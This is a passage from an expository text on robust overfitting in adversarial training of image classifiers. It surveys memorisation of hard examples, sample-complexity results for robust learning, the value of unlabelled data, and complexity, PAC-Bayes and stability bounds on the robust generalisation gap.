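Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute the overfitting to the labels of difficult images. A training label assigns all its probability to one class. If an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, an attack can move it across that boundary, and full confidence in the original class is then the wrong target. A label that is correct for the original image can therefore act as noise during adversarial training, and a network that eventually fits it has memorised that image.

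Networks can memorise on this scale. Dong and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, and a network trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. Plain adversarial training failed to converge on the same task, so the ability to memorise depends on the training method as well as the network. They also ranked all the training images by adversarial loss in two networks trained from different random starting points. The rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, where 1 means identical order, so images that were hard for one network were usually hard for the other.

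Experiments that change the training set give stronger evidence. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time. Networks trained on the easiest 10,000 showed no robust overfitting, those trained on a random 10,000 overfit as usual, and those trained on the hardest 10,000 overfit more severely and performed poorly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, removed images from the full set. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. Removing the hardest images also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 87.19% to 84.70%, so training on them helps the network classify unattacked images but not attacked ones.

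Lee and colleagues also found that a network can reach 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if it trains on them, but gets 0% if it does not. This contrast is partly due to how they selected the images, which networks had got wrong for much of training. Comparing ordinary and adversarial training on only the 10,000 hardest images gives stronger evidence. Ordinary training on these images gave 77.60% ordinary test accuracy, about the same as training on the 10,000 easiest, while adversarial training on them gave 8.68% robust test accuracy, worse than guessing among ten classes.

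Which images are hard depends on the network. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each design, using six robust training methods and ten random seeds. They then counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack, with each network taken at its best epoch. There were 8,979 such images for a small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. When they replaced up to a fifth of a set of learnable images with these "unlearnable" ones, the gap between robust training and test accuracy grew with the share replaced.

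They also proved that a few such examples can be enough to cause overfitting. In their model, a two-layer network learns a feature that it can use robustly, but a small number of training examples carry a different feature that it cannot represent. Without those examples, robust test error tends to zero. With them, the network can keep lowering its training loss on them only by memorising the random noise in each one, and it does so. An attacker can exploit the memorised noise on new inputs, so robust test error stays at about one half or more, even though the test set contains only learnable examples. The proof requires the input dimension to be at least on the order of the square of the sample size, which is far from true for CIFAR-10. It shows that this mechanism is possible but doesn't establish how much of the CIFAR-10 gap it causes.

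Changing the labels gives some idea of the size of the effect. In distillation, a network learns from the probabilities that another network, the teacher, assigns to the classes. Lee and Chung compared a teacher that was confident on the unlearnable images with one that was uncertain about them. Averaged over five distillation methods, the final gap between training and test robust accuracy was 53.20 points with the confident teacher and 28.13 points with the uncertain one. Robust test accuracy fell 7.23 points from its peak with the confident teacher, but only 0.53 points with the uncertain one. The teachers also differed in other ways, so confidence on those images may not explain the whole improvement.

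### An apparent contradiction

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) left some examples out of training according to their current loss. Leaving out low-loss examples eliminated robust overfitting, while leaving out high-loss examples from about epoch 100 did not. If hard examples have high loss, these results seem to contradict the claim that hard examples cause robust overfitting.

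But an example's loss changes during training, and most of the harm came from examples whose loss had become low only after the learning rate fell. These could be hard images that the network has just memorised, and removing them once their loss is low prevents the network from fitting them further. On this reading, the learning-rate and memorisation accounts are compatible, because the cut in learning rate determines when the network can fit the remaining images, and their difficulty determines which ones cause the harm. Yu, Han and colleagues suggest instead that attacks on these examples have become too weak to be useful for training. Tracking individual images would help to decide between the two interpretations by showing whether the newly low-loss images are also hard for other networks.

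### Noisy labels and smooth models

*Does Order Matter* derives a gap from noise that is in the labels before any attack. Let $\sigma^2$ be the lowest squared loss that any predictor can reach in the population. Suppose a trained model has ordinary training loss $t$, and its output changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the input. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ can add at most $K\varepsilon$ to the error on any example, so the training adversarial loss is at most $(\sqrt t+K\varepsilon)^2$. The test adversarial loss is at least $\sigma^2$. Hence

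$$L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P)-L_\varepsilon(\hat\theta;P_n)\;\ge\;\sigma^2-(\sqrt t+K\varepsilon)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $t=0.01$ and $K\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.21. A model that fits noisy labels this well and changes this slowly must have a much lower loss on its training sample than on new data.

This explains why a robust gap exists but not why it exceeds the ordinary one. The same formula gives 0.24 at $\varepsilon=0$, so the guaranteed gap is largest with no adversary, and it reaches zero at $K\varepsilon=0.4$. The actual gap may still grow with $\varepsilon$, since the formula is only a lower bound. The proof is also for squared loss, whereas the experiments on robust overfitting use classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

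### What a larger perturbation budget does

The accounts make different predictions for larger budgets. Liu, Huang and colleagues proved for a linear classifier that the disadvantage of training on hard rather than easy examples grows with the budget, and their networks overfitted more severely at larger budgets. Wang and colleagues predicted that robust overfitting would first increase with the budget and then decrease, because a weak attacker introduces few non-robust features to memorise, while a very strong one prevents the network from fitting the attacked images even after the learning rate drops. In their CIFAR-10 tests with budgets up to 20/255, robust overfitting was worst at around 10/255.

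These results conflict less than they seem to. The linear analysis assumes that the classifier can still separate every attacked training example, whereas Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to a failure to fit attacked examples. The regression example, where training always returns zero, is an extreme case of the same failure.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found a similar peak when they measured how much a network's predictions vary with the sample it trains on. This variance rose with the budget, peaked near the point where the network could only just fit its training set, and then fell, which is evidence against explanations that predict a steady rise. They measured error on unattacked test images, and most of that error was bias, the part that remains after averaging over training samples.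 Bias kept increasing with the budget, so a budget large enough to reduce overfitting can still produce a worse model.

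## How many examples does robust learning need?

The explanations so far concern particular ways of training. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that, for some data, a sample large enough for good ordinary accuracy can be too small for good robust accuracy, whatever the model or training algorithm. They started from a CIFAR-10 network that fitted its training images even under attack but had a robust test accuracy of only 47%, about 50 points below its robust training accuracy.

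### Two Gaussian classes

In their main model the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input $x$ has $d$ coordinates. Coordinate $j$ equals $y\mu_j$ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner knows this much but not the mean vector $\mu$, whose length is $\sqrt d$. A simple way to learn is to average the examples after multiplying each by its label,

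$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i,$$

and to predict the sign of $w\cdot x$ for a new input.

If the noise is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, a learner can reach an ordinary error of at most 1% with high probability from a single example. The same learner reaches 1% robust error against an adversary who may move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ if it has a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that when the noise is of order $d^{1/4}$, every algorithm with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples has a robust error of almost one half. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy.

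The robust error of a linear classifier has an exact formula. The best attack moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Before the attack, $y\,w\cdot x$ is normal with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. So, with $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

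$$\text{robust error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the ordinary error.

### A case in 10,000 dimensions

Let $d=10{,}000$, every $\mu_j=1$, $\sigma=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$. Each coordinate of $w$ is then 1 plus an estimation error with standard deviation $10/\sqrt n$. In a typical sample, $w\cdot\mu$ is close to 10,000 and $\|w\|_2$ is close to $100\sqrt{1+100/n}$.

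With one example, $\|w\|_2$ is about 1,005, so the ordinary error is $\Phi(-10{,}000/10{,}050)=\Phi(-0.995)$, or 16%. (The 1% guarantee requires noise below about 0.9 in this dimension.) The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 10 is 8.02, which makes $\|w\|_1$ about 80,200. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 16,040, more than the 10,000 available, and the robust error is $\Phi(6{,}040/10{,}050)=\Phi(0.60)$, or 73%. The same calculation for larger samples gives:

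| $n$ | $\lVert w\rVert_2$ | $\lVert w\rVert_1$ | Loss of score to the attack | Ordinary test error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,005 | 80,200 | 16,040 | 16% | 73% |
| 4 | 510 | 40,700 | 8,140 | 2.5% | 36% |
| 10 | 332 | 26,500 | 5,300 | 0.13% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 141 | 11,700 | 2,330 | near zero | near zero |

Training robust error is zero in every row, so the last column is also the gap between training and test robust error. The training error is zero because the noise in a training example is also part of $w$, so the example's own score is about $10{,}000+1{,}000{,}000/n$. Even at $n=100$ that is 20,000, far more than the attack can remove.

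Small estimation errors do so much harm because there are 10,000 of them and the adversary can use them all. The errors have random signs, so they mostly cancel in $w\cdot\mu$, but they cannot cancel in $\|w\|_1$. The adversary chooses the direction of each move separately, so it gains as much from a weight that is pure noise as from a correct weight of the same size.

This also explains why the number of examples needed grows with $\sqrt d$. When noise dominates the weights, $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.8\,d\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the attack outweighs the signal, $w\cdot\mu\approx d$, if $n$ is below about $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=d^{1/4}$, this threshold is $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Here robust error drops below one half between the second and third examples. In a million dimensions, where $\sigma$ would be 31.6, the same drop would take about 26 examples, although one example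 would still give an ordinary error of 16%.

### Why no algorithm escapes

The lower bound has to cover every algorithm, so the proof looks at what anyone could know after seeing the sample. Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution. Given $n$ examples with label-weighted average $w$, the best estimate of the mean is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,w.$$

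As far as the learner can tell, new positive examples are normally distributed around $\hat\mu$ and new negative examples around $-\hat\mu$, with the same spread. If no coordinate of $\hat\mu$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract $\hat\mu$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one, without knowing anything about the classifier. Both classes then look identical to the learner, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

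It works when the sample size $n$ is small, because the coordinates of $\hat\mu$ then have a small standard deviation, $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. The largest of the $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times this standard deviation, which is why the condition on $n$ includes $\log d$. With a safety margin, the condition is $n\le\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$.

In the 10,000-dimensional case the right-hand side is only 0.05, so the lower bound is vacuous. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\sigma=d^{1/4}$, the bound rules out learning from one example only above about ten million dimensions. The 73% figure is specific to the averaging learner. A learner that knew all the coordinates of $\mu$ were equal could average across the coordinates of a single example, estimate their common value to within about 0.1, and have almost no robust error. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm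 with suitable prior knowledge about images might need less data, because their bound applies to algorithms that must work for most values of $\mu$.

The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of noise. In their second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robust accuracy. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs only one example for both. On MNIST, where pixels are mostly black or white, a built-in rounding layer substantially reduced the number of images that networks needed for robustness. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where colours are continuous.

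Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, found that robustness also requires more examples when a model learns from labelled examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. For a family of Gaussian tasks, an adversarially pretrained model with enough layers can approach the lowest possible robust error on a new task, with an excess that shrinks as one over the number of examples. Reaching the same excess takes more examples than it does in ordinary prediction.

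### Guarantees for every distribution

Learning theorists more often fix a class of classifiers and ask how many examples are enough for any population. For ordinary error, the answer depends on the VC dimension $v$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class makes no mistakes, about $v/\eta$ examples are enough to reduce the error to $\eta$, and choosing any classifier that fits the sample nearly achieves this.

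Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that a learner that must choose a classifier from the class can fail completely for robust error. A version of their construction starts with $3m$ well-separated inputs, all with the correct label +1. For each choice of $m$ of these inputs, the class has one classifier that labels every point +1 except for $m$ weak points, one within the adversary's reach of each chosen input. No two classifiers share a weak point, so no pair of inputs can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is at most 1.

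Suppose the population puts equal weight on $2m$ of the inputs. The classifier whose weak points all lie near the other $m$ has zero robust error. A learner who sees $m$ examples can avoid weak points near those, but cannot tell which of the unseen inputs belong to the population. On average, at least half of the chosen classifier's weak points lie near inputs in the population, so its robust error averages at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues joined such classes for every $m$ into a single class of VC dimension 1 in which every sample size is too small for some population.

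The learner can avoid this problem by using a predictor outside the class. Because no two classifiers share a weak point, a majority vote of any three outputs +1 everywhere and has zero robust error, although no single member of the class does. Montasser and colleagues proved that a more elaborate vote works for every class of finite VC dimension and every adversary. Their bound on the number of examples also depends on the dual VC dimension $v^*$, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers reversed and can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$.

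*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) removed that factor. The table omits constants and the term for the confidence level. In it, $\eta$ is the permitted excess over the best robust error in the class.

| Result | Examples if some classifier in the class is perfectly robust | Examples in general |
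|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | $vv^*/\eta$, times logarithms | $vv^*/\eta^2$, times logarithms |
| Montasser, 2026 | $v/\eta$ | $v/\eta^2$, times logarithms |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026 | $v/\eta$ | $v/\eta^2$ |

The last row matches the best possible rates for ordinary learning. Robustness therefore adds at most a constant factor to the number of examples needed, over all distributions and perturbation sets.

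Both new methods train many robust classifiers on random parts of the sample and take a majority vote. An attacker facing a single classifier can choose a perturbation that fools that classifier, but to defeat the vote, the same perturbation has to fool half the classifiers. Montasser proved that the expected share of classifiers fooled by the perturbation that fools the most falls roughly as $v/n$, even in cases where each classifier's robust error never falls.

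Hanneke and Shaeiri use a counting argument. They train a robust classifier on each of the $2^n$ subsets of the sample. Suppose that for $q$ of the examples, the majority vote of the classifiers trained without that example is wrong at some perturbation of it. Then at least half of those classifiers are wrong at that perturbation, while every classifier trained with the example is correct there. So if a classifier is wrong at one of these $q$ perturbations, the corresponding example was missing from its training subset. There are $2^q$ ways to leave examples out, but a class of VC dimension $v$ can produce only about $q^v$ patterns of mistakes. Careful counting gives $q\le60v$, so the expected robust error on a new example is at most $60v/n$.

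For a class with $v=1{,}000$, this particular bound falls below 100% only with more than 60,000 examples, which exceeds CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The vote also requires extra computation. Montasser proved that for some classes a learner that relies on a robust training routine must run it at least $v^*$ times, however many examples it has. Both papers assume that each run finds the exact minimum of training robust error, which adversarial training of a neural network only approximates. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether such votes would reduce robust overfitting in practice.

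These results are consistent with those of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers in the 10,000-dimensional example have VC dimension 10,000, so a guarantee for every distribution requires tens of thousands of examples with or without an adversary. Gaussian data are much easier to learn from than the worst case, especially for ordinary learning, which can succeed with one example where robust learning needs ten or more.

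Weaker demands can also reduce the number of examples. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) compares the learner's error with the lowest error any classifier achieves against a slightly stronger adversary. Before the new results, this was the main way to avoid an exponential dependence on $v$, but Montasser notes that the best bound of this kind still grew with the dimension of the input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* lets a classifier fail on a small share $\rho$ of the perturbations of each input. For some classes, the lowest training loss approaches the lowest population loss at the ordinary rate when $\rho$ is 1%, but protecting against every perturbation multiplies the number of examples needed by a factor of order $\log(1/0.01)$, about 4.6.

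A strong enough adversary can even make learning easier. If it can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers are worth considering. Montasser and colleagues point out that if one of them makes no errors, a single example is enough to identify it, even when the class has infinite VC dimension.

### Examples without labels

Much of the extra data that robust learning needs can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into an accuracy part, which requires correct labels, and a stability part, which measures whether a perturbation changes the prediction. Unlabelled inputs are enough to reduce the stability part.

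Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved how much unlabelled data can help in the Gaussian model. Their method, self-training, fits an ordinary classifier to the labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and then fits a new classifier to those. In the 10,000-dimensional case, one labelled example gives a classifier that is right about 84% of the time. Suppose this classifier labels 100 new inputs, and we average them as before. Correct labels add $\mu$ and wrong labels subtract it, so the average contains about $(0.84-0.16)\mu=0.68\mu$, while the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $10/\sqrt{100}=1$. The signal-to-noise ratio is the same as with $100\times0.68^2\approx46$ correctly labelled examples. Self-training therefore reduces robust error from 73% to about 0.003% using only one true label.

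*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) analyses unlabelled data in the same model. Its general theorem requires a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs, and the number of labelled examples needed grows at the same rate. The extra data that robustness requires in this model can therefore all be unlabelled.

To separate the value of inputs from the value of labels, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN images and used self-training. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. But the extra inputs have to be relevant. If only half the unlabelled inputs carry signal about the classes, the theory requires twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many in total.

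Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, use the same Gaussian argument to support a training method that makes predictions consistent across altered copies of an image. By their theorem, on the order of $\sqrt d$ unlabelled points can fill the gap between ordinary and robust learning. But they note that methods of this kind usually create these points by altering the training images. Such copies are not new draws from $P$, so the theorem gives little reason to expect them to reduce statistical error in the same way.

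### More data can widen a different gap

The gap in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) is between an adversarially trained model and an ordinarily trained one, so the paper doesn't contradict the results above. A one-dimensional example shows how that gap can grow. Let the input $x$ be the label $y$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 10, let the model have a single weight $w$ between −1 and 1, and let the loss be $-y\,w\,x$. The adversary can move the input by 2, which is more than the true mean of 1.

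Ordinary training sets $w$ to the sign of the average of $y_ix_i$. Adversarial training does the same if that average is larger than 2 in absolute value, and otherwise sets $w=0$, because the attack would cost more than the input is worth. The expected values are:

| $n$ | Ordinary test loss, ordinary training | Ordinary test loss, adversarial training | Difference between the models | Adversarial generalisation gap |
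|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.080 | −0.078 | 0.002 | 7.78 |
| 100 | −0.683 | −0.157 | 0.525 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | −1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 |

With little data, noise often makes a weak input look strong, so adversarial training behaves like ordinary training. With more data, adversarial training learns that the input is too weak to use against this adversary. The adversarially trained model then differs more from the ordinarily trained one, even as the adversarial generalisation gap closes. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also measures accuracy on unattacked test data, and reports that more training data can raise it, lower it, or make it fall for a while before it improves again.

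### The part of the loss that data cannot remove

Test adversarial loss stays above the ordinary level even after the gap closes. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, calculate how much remains when the only assumption is that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input. They measure robust error in excess of the lowest possible ordinary error. For the best method on the hardest distribution, this excess is the sum of a statistical term, which shrinks with $n$ at the same rate as in ordinary learning, and an adversarial term, which depends on the budget but not on $n$.

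Take inputs with 10 coordinates, and let the label probability change at most in proportion to distance. Suppose also that the share of inputs whose label probability lies within $t$ of one half is at most proportional to $\sqrt t$. The excess is then of order

$$n^{-1/8}+\varepsilon^{3/4}.$$

Halving the first term takes 256 times as much data. The second would remain even if the learner knew $P$ exactly, because some inputs lie so close to the boundary between classes that no classifier can protect them all. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when $n=\varepsilon^{-6}$, which is a million examples for a budget of 0.1. With more examples than that, the adversary accounts for more of the excess than the finite sample does.

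## What do model complexity and Wasserstein distance say about the gap?

Results on sample size describe what a good learner could achieve, but they do not quantify the gap for a particular trained network. Theorists bound that gap from above in two main ways. Complexity bounds grow with the variety of models training could have returned, and transport bounds grow with the Wasserstein distance between $P_n$ and $P$.

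### Covering every model at once

With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, Hoeffding's margin is 0.55 percentage points for a model chosen in advance. Since training picks its model by looking at the data, the bound has to cover every candidate. If there are $M$ of them, we can let the bound for each one fail on a share $\delta/M$ of samples. The share of samples on which any of them fails is then at most $\delta$, and the margin becomes

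$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a thousand candidates, the margin is only 1.0 point. But a network with 11 million parameters of 32 bits each, about the size of a ResNet-18, has $2^{352{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The margin is then about 4,900 points, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

Counting models gives a loose bound because it treats two networks as unrelated even if their weights differ only in the last decimal place and their losses are almost equal. Tighter bounds depend on how differently the models behave.

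### Rademacher complexity

Give each training example a random sign $\sigma_i$, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the model whose adversarial losses best match the signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average quality of the best match:

$$\mathcal{R}_n(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x_i+u,y_i)\Big].$$

It is large if the class contains a model to fit any pattern of noise. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that the standard theorem carries over to adversarial loss, because adversarial loss is just another function of the example with the same range. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\theta$ satisfies

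$$L_\varepsilon(\theta;P)\le L_\varepsilon(\theta;P_n)+2\mathcal{R}_n(\varepsilon)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is only 0.018, so whether the bound is useful depends on the complexity. If the loss is 0 or 1 and the class can match every pattern of signs, the complexity is 1/2 and the bound is vacuous. Large networks come close to this, as Dong and colleagues found with random labels. An informative bound therefore requires restricting the class further, usually by limiting the size of the weights.

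### The extra term for linear classifiers

Yin and colleagues worked out the effect of such a limit for linear classifiers. Let the score be $w\cdot x$, let the adversary move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, and let the weights satisfy $\|w\|_p\le W$. As in the Gaussian model, the attack lowers the score of the correct label by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. When we multiply the attacked scores by random signs and average, the attack contributes

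$$-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i.$$

The average of $n$ random signs is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. Whenever it is negative, a model with large $\|w\|_1$ matches the signs better, and $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $Wd^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. Yin and colleagues proved that the complexity of the scores satisfies

$$\max\Big\{\mathcal{R}_n(0),\;c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\;\le\;\mathcal{R}_n(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\mathcal{R}_n(0)+\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}$$

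for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of $w$, the extra term grows as $\sqrt d$. If it is on $\|w\|_1$, the dimension disappears.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended this to attacks in any $\ell_p$ norm. When the weights satisfy $\|w\|_s\le W$, the extra term is at most

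$$\varepsilon W\,\frac{\max\{d^{\,1-1/p-1/s},\,1\}}{2\sqrt n},$$

in the form that Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, give it. A Euclidean attack on weights of limited Euclidean length therefore costs the same in every dimension. The dimension matters only when the attack norm and the weight norm are badly matched, as when an attacker can move every pixel but the limit on the weights is Euclidean.

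The importance of the extra term also depends on the data. For images with $d = 3{,}072$ pixel values between 0 and 1 and a root mean square of 0.5, the Euclidean length is $0.5\sqrt d$, so the ordinary complexity of linear scores is about $0.5\,W\sqrt{d/n}$. At a budget of 8/255, the attack adds at most $0.031\,W\sqrt{d/n}$, less than a tenth as much. Both terms contain $\sqrt d$, and on such images the extra one is far too small to explain why robust gaps are so much larger than ordinary ones. The extra term matters more when most input coordinates are close to zero.

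For networks, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form. They limited the product of the layers' spectral norms (a matrix's spectral norm is the most by which it can lengthen a vector) and showed that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times this limit times

$$\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

where $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared training inputs. For the images above, the first term is again $0.5\sqrt{d/n}$ and the second $0.031\sqrt{d/n}$.

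The theory suggests penalising $\|w\|_1$, and on 1,000 MNIST images this reduced the adversarial generalisation error of linear classifiers. The penalty transfers poorly to deep networks on CIFAR-10, where Rice and colleagues found that it did worse than early stopping.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and the size of the weights

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how precisely one has to specify the trained weights. One chooses a distribution $\pi$ over weights before seeing any data, and after training adds random noise $u$ to the weights $w$. If a lot of noise doesn't change the model's predictions, the distribution of $w+u$ can be broad, and its KL divergence from $\pi$ is then small.

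To state the bound, define the margin as the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Let $\hat R_\gamma(w)$ be the share of training examples whose margin some allowed perturbation can reduce to $\gamma$ or less, and $R_0(w)$ the robust error in the population. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every worst-case margin by less than $\gamma/2$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples,

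$$R_0(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u,\pi)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

The difficulty is that changing the weights also changes the worst perturbation, so the network's output may move for two reasons at once. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, got round this with a short inequality. If $g_w(x')$ is the margin at a perturbed input $x'$, then

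$$\Big|\min_{x'}g_w(x')-\min_{x'}g_{w'}(x')\Big|\le\max_{x'}\big|g_w(x')-g_{w'}(x')\big|.$$

To see why, suppose $w$ has the higher minimum. At the input where the margin of $w'$ is smallest, the margin of $w$ is at least the minimum for $w$, so the two margins differ there by at least as much as the two minima do. Changing the weights therefore changes the worst-case margin by no more than the largest change in the ordinary margin over the inputs the adversary can reach.

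For a network with $k$ layers of weights $W_1,\dots,W_k$, at most $h$ units per layer and ReLU activations, on inputs of Euclidean length at most $B$, their bound under a Euclidean attack is

$$R_0(w)-\hat R_\gamma(w)\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2k^2h\ln(kh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(kn/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}\right),$$

$$\Phi(w)=\prod_{i=1}^k\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

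Here $\|W_i\|_2$ is the spectral norm and $\|W_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ recovers the known bound for ordinary training. For attacks on every pixel, $B$ becomes the largest pixel value, and the bound gains a factor of $\sqrt d$ with or without an adversary. With pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 8/255 raises the main term by only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that extra terms in earlier robust bounds came from the proofs and do not explain the large gaps seen in practice. They suggest that the weights and margins explain the gaps instead. In their experiments with VGG networks, an older convolutional design, $\Phi$ was much larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is a correlation across two kinds of training, so it does not establish that large weights cause the gap.

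The bound is also far too large to use. Xiao and colleagues report values above $10^9$ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, although a gap between error rates cannot exceed 1. Most of this comes from the product of norms. Sixteen layers, each with a spectral norm of 3, contribute a factor of $3^{16}$, about 43 million. Since the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, reducing it from $10^9$ to 1 by collecting data would take $10^{18}$ times as many images. Bounds of this kind are also too large for ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues note that non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds exist for networks whose weights are drawn at random.

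In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) compare this bound with an earlier one by Farnia and colleagues, which covers only particular attacks and assumes that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input never falls below some $\kappa>0$. The earlier bound tends to infinity as $\kappa$ tends to zero, which is a serious weakness because the gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes wherever a network is confident and correct. Jin and colleagues also derive a bound that allows the random weights to be correlated, and they report that penalising those correlations during training improved robustness on several datasets. This result is weak evidence for the bound, because a penalty can help even if the bound behind it is loose.

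### Stability bounds and the kinks in adversarial loss

A bound on the gap can also depend on the training procedure. A procedure is $\beta$-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes its expected loss on any input by at most $\beta$. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) restates, for the robust case, a theorem that the expected gap between training and test adversarial loss is then at most $\beta$. The proof swaps a training example for a fresh one. The original example contributes to training loss before the swap and to test loss after it, and stability limits the difference.

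Suppose two runs of stochastic gradient descent use samples that differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually with the parameters, and the steps are small enough, the runs move further apart only when they reach the example that differs. This happens about $T/n$ times in $T$ updates. With step size $\alpha$ and slope at most $L$, this gives a bound of order $L\alpha T/n$. For smooth losses that are not convex, *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) quotes a bound of order $T^q/n$, with $q$ between 0 and 1. Both bounds shrink as the sample grows.

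Adversarial loss may not be smooth even when the ordinary loss is. In the earlier example with a single draw $z$, the adversarial loss is $(|\theta-z|+\varepsilon)^2$. Its slope jumps from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$ as $\theta$ passes $z$, because the attacker switches sides. Two runs with almost equal values of $\theta$ on opposite sides of $z$ therefore move in opposite directions, and a single update on the same example can leave them $4\varepsilon\alpha$ apart.

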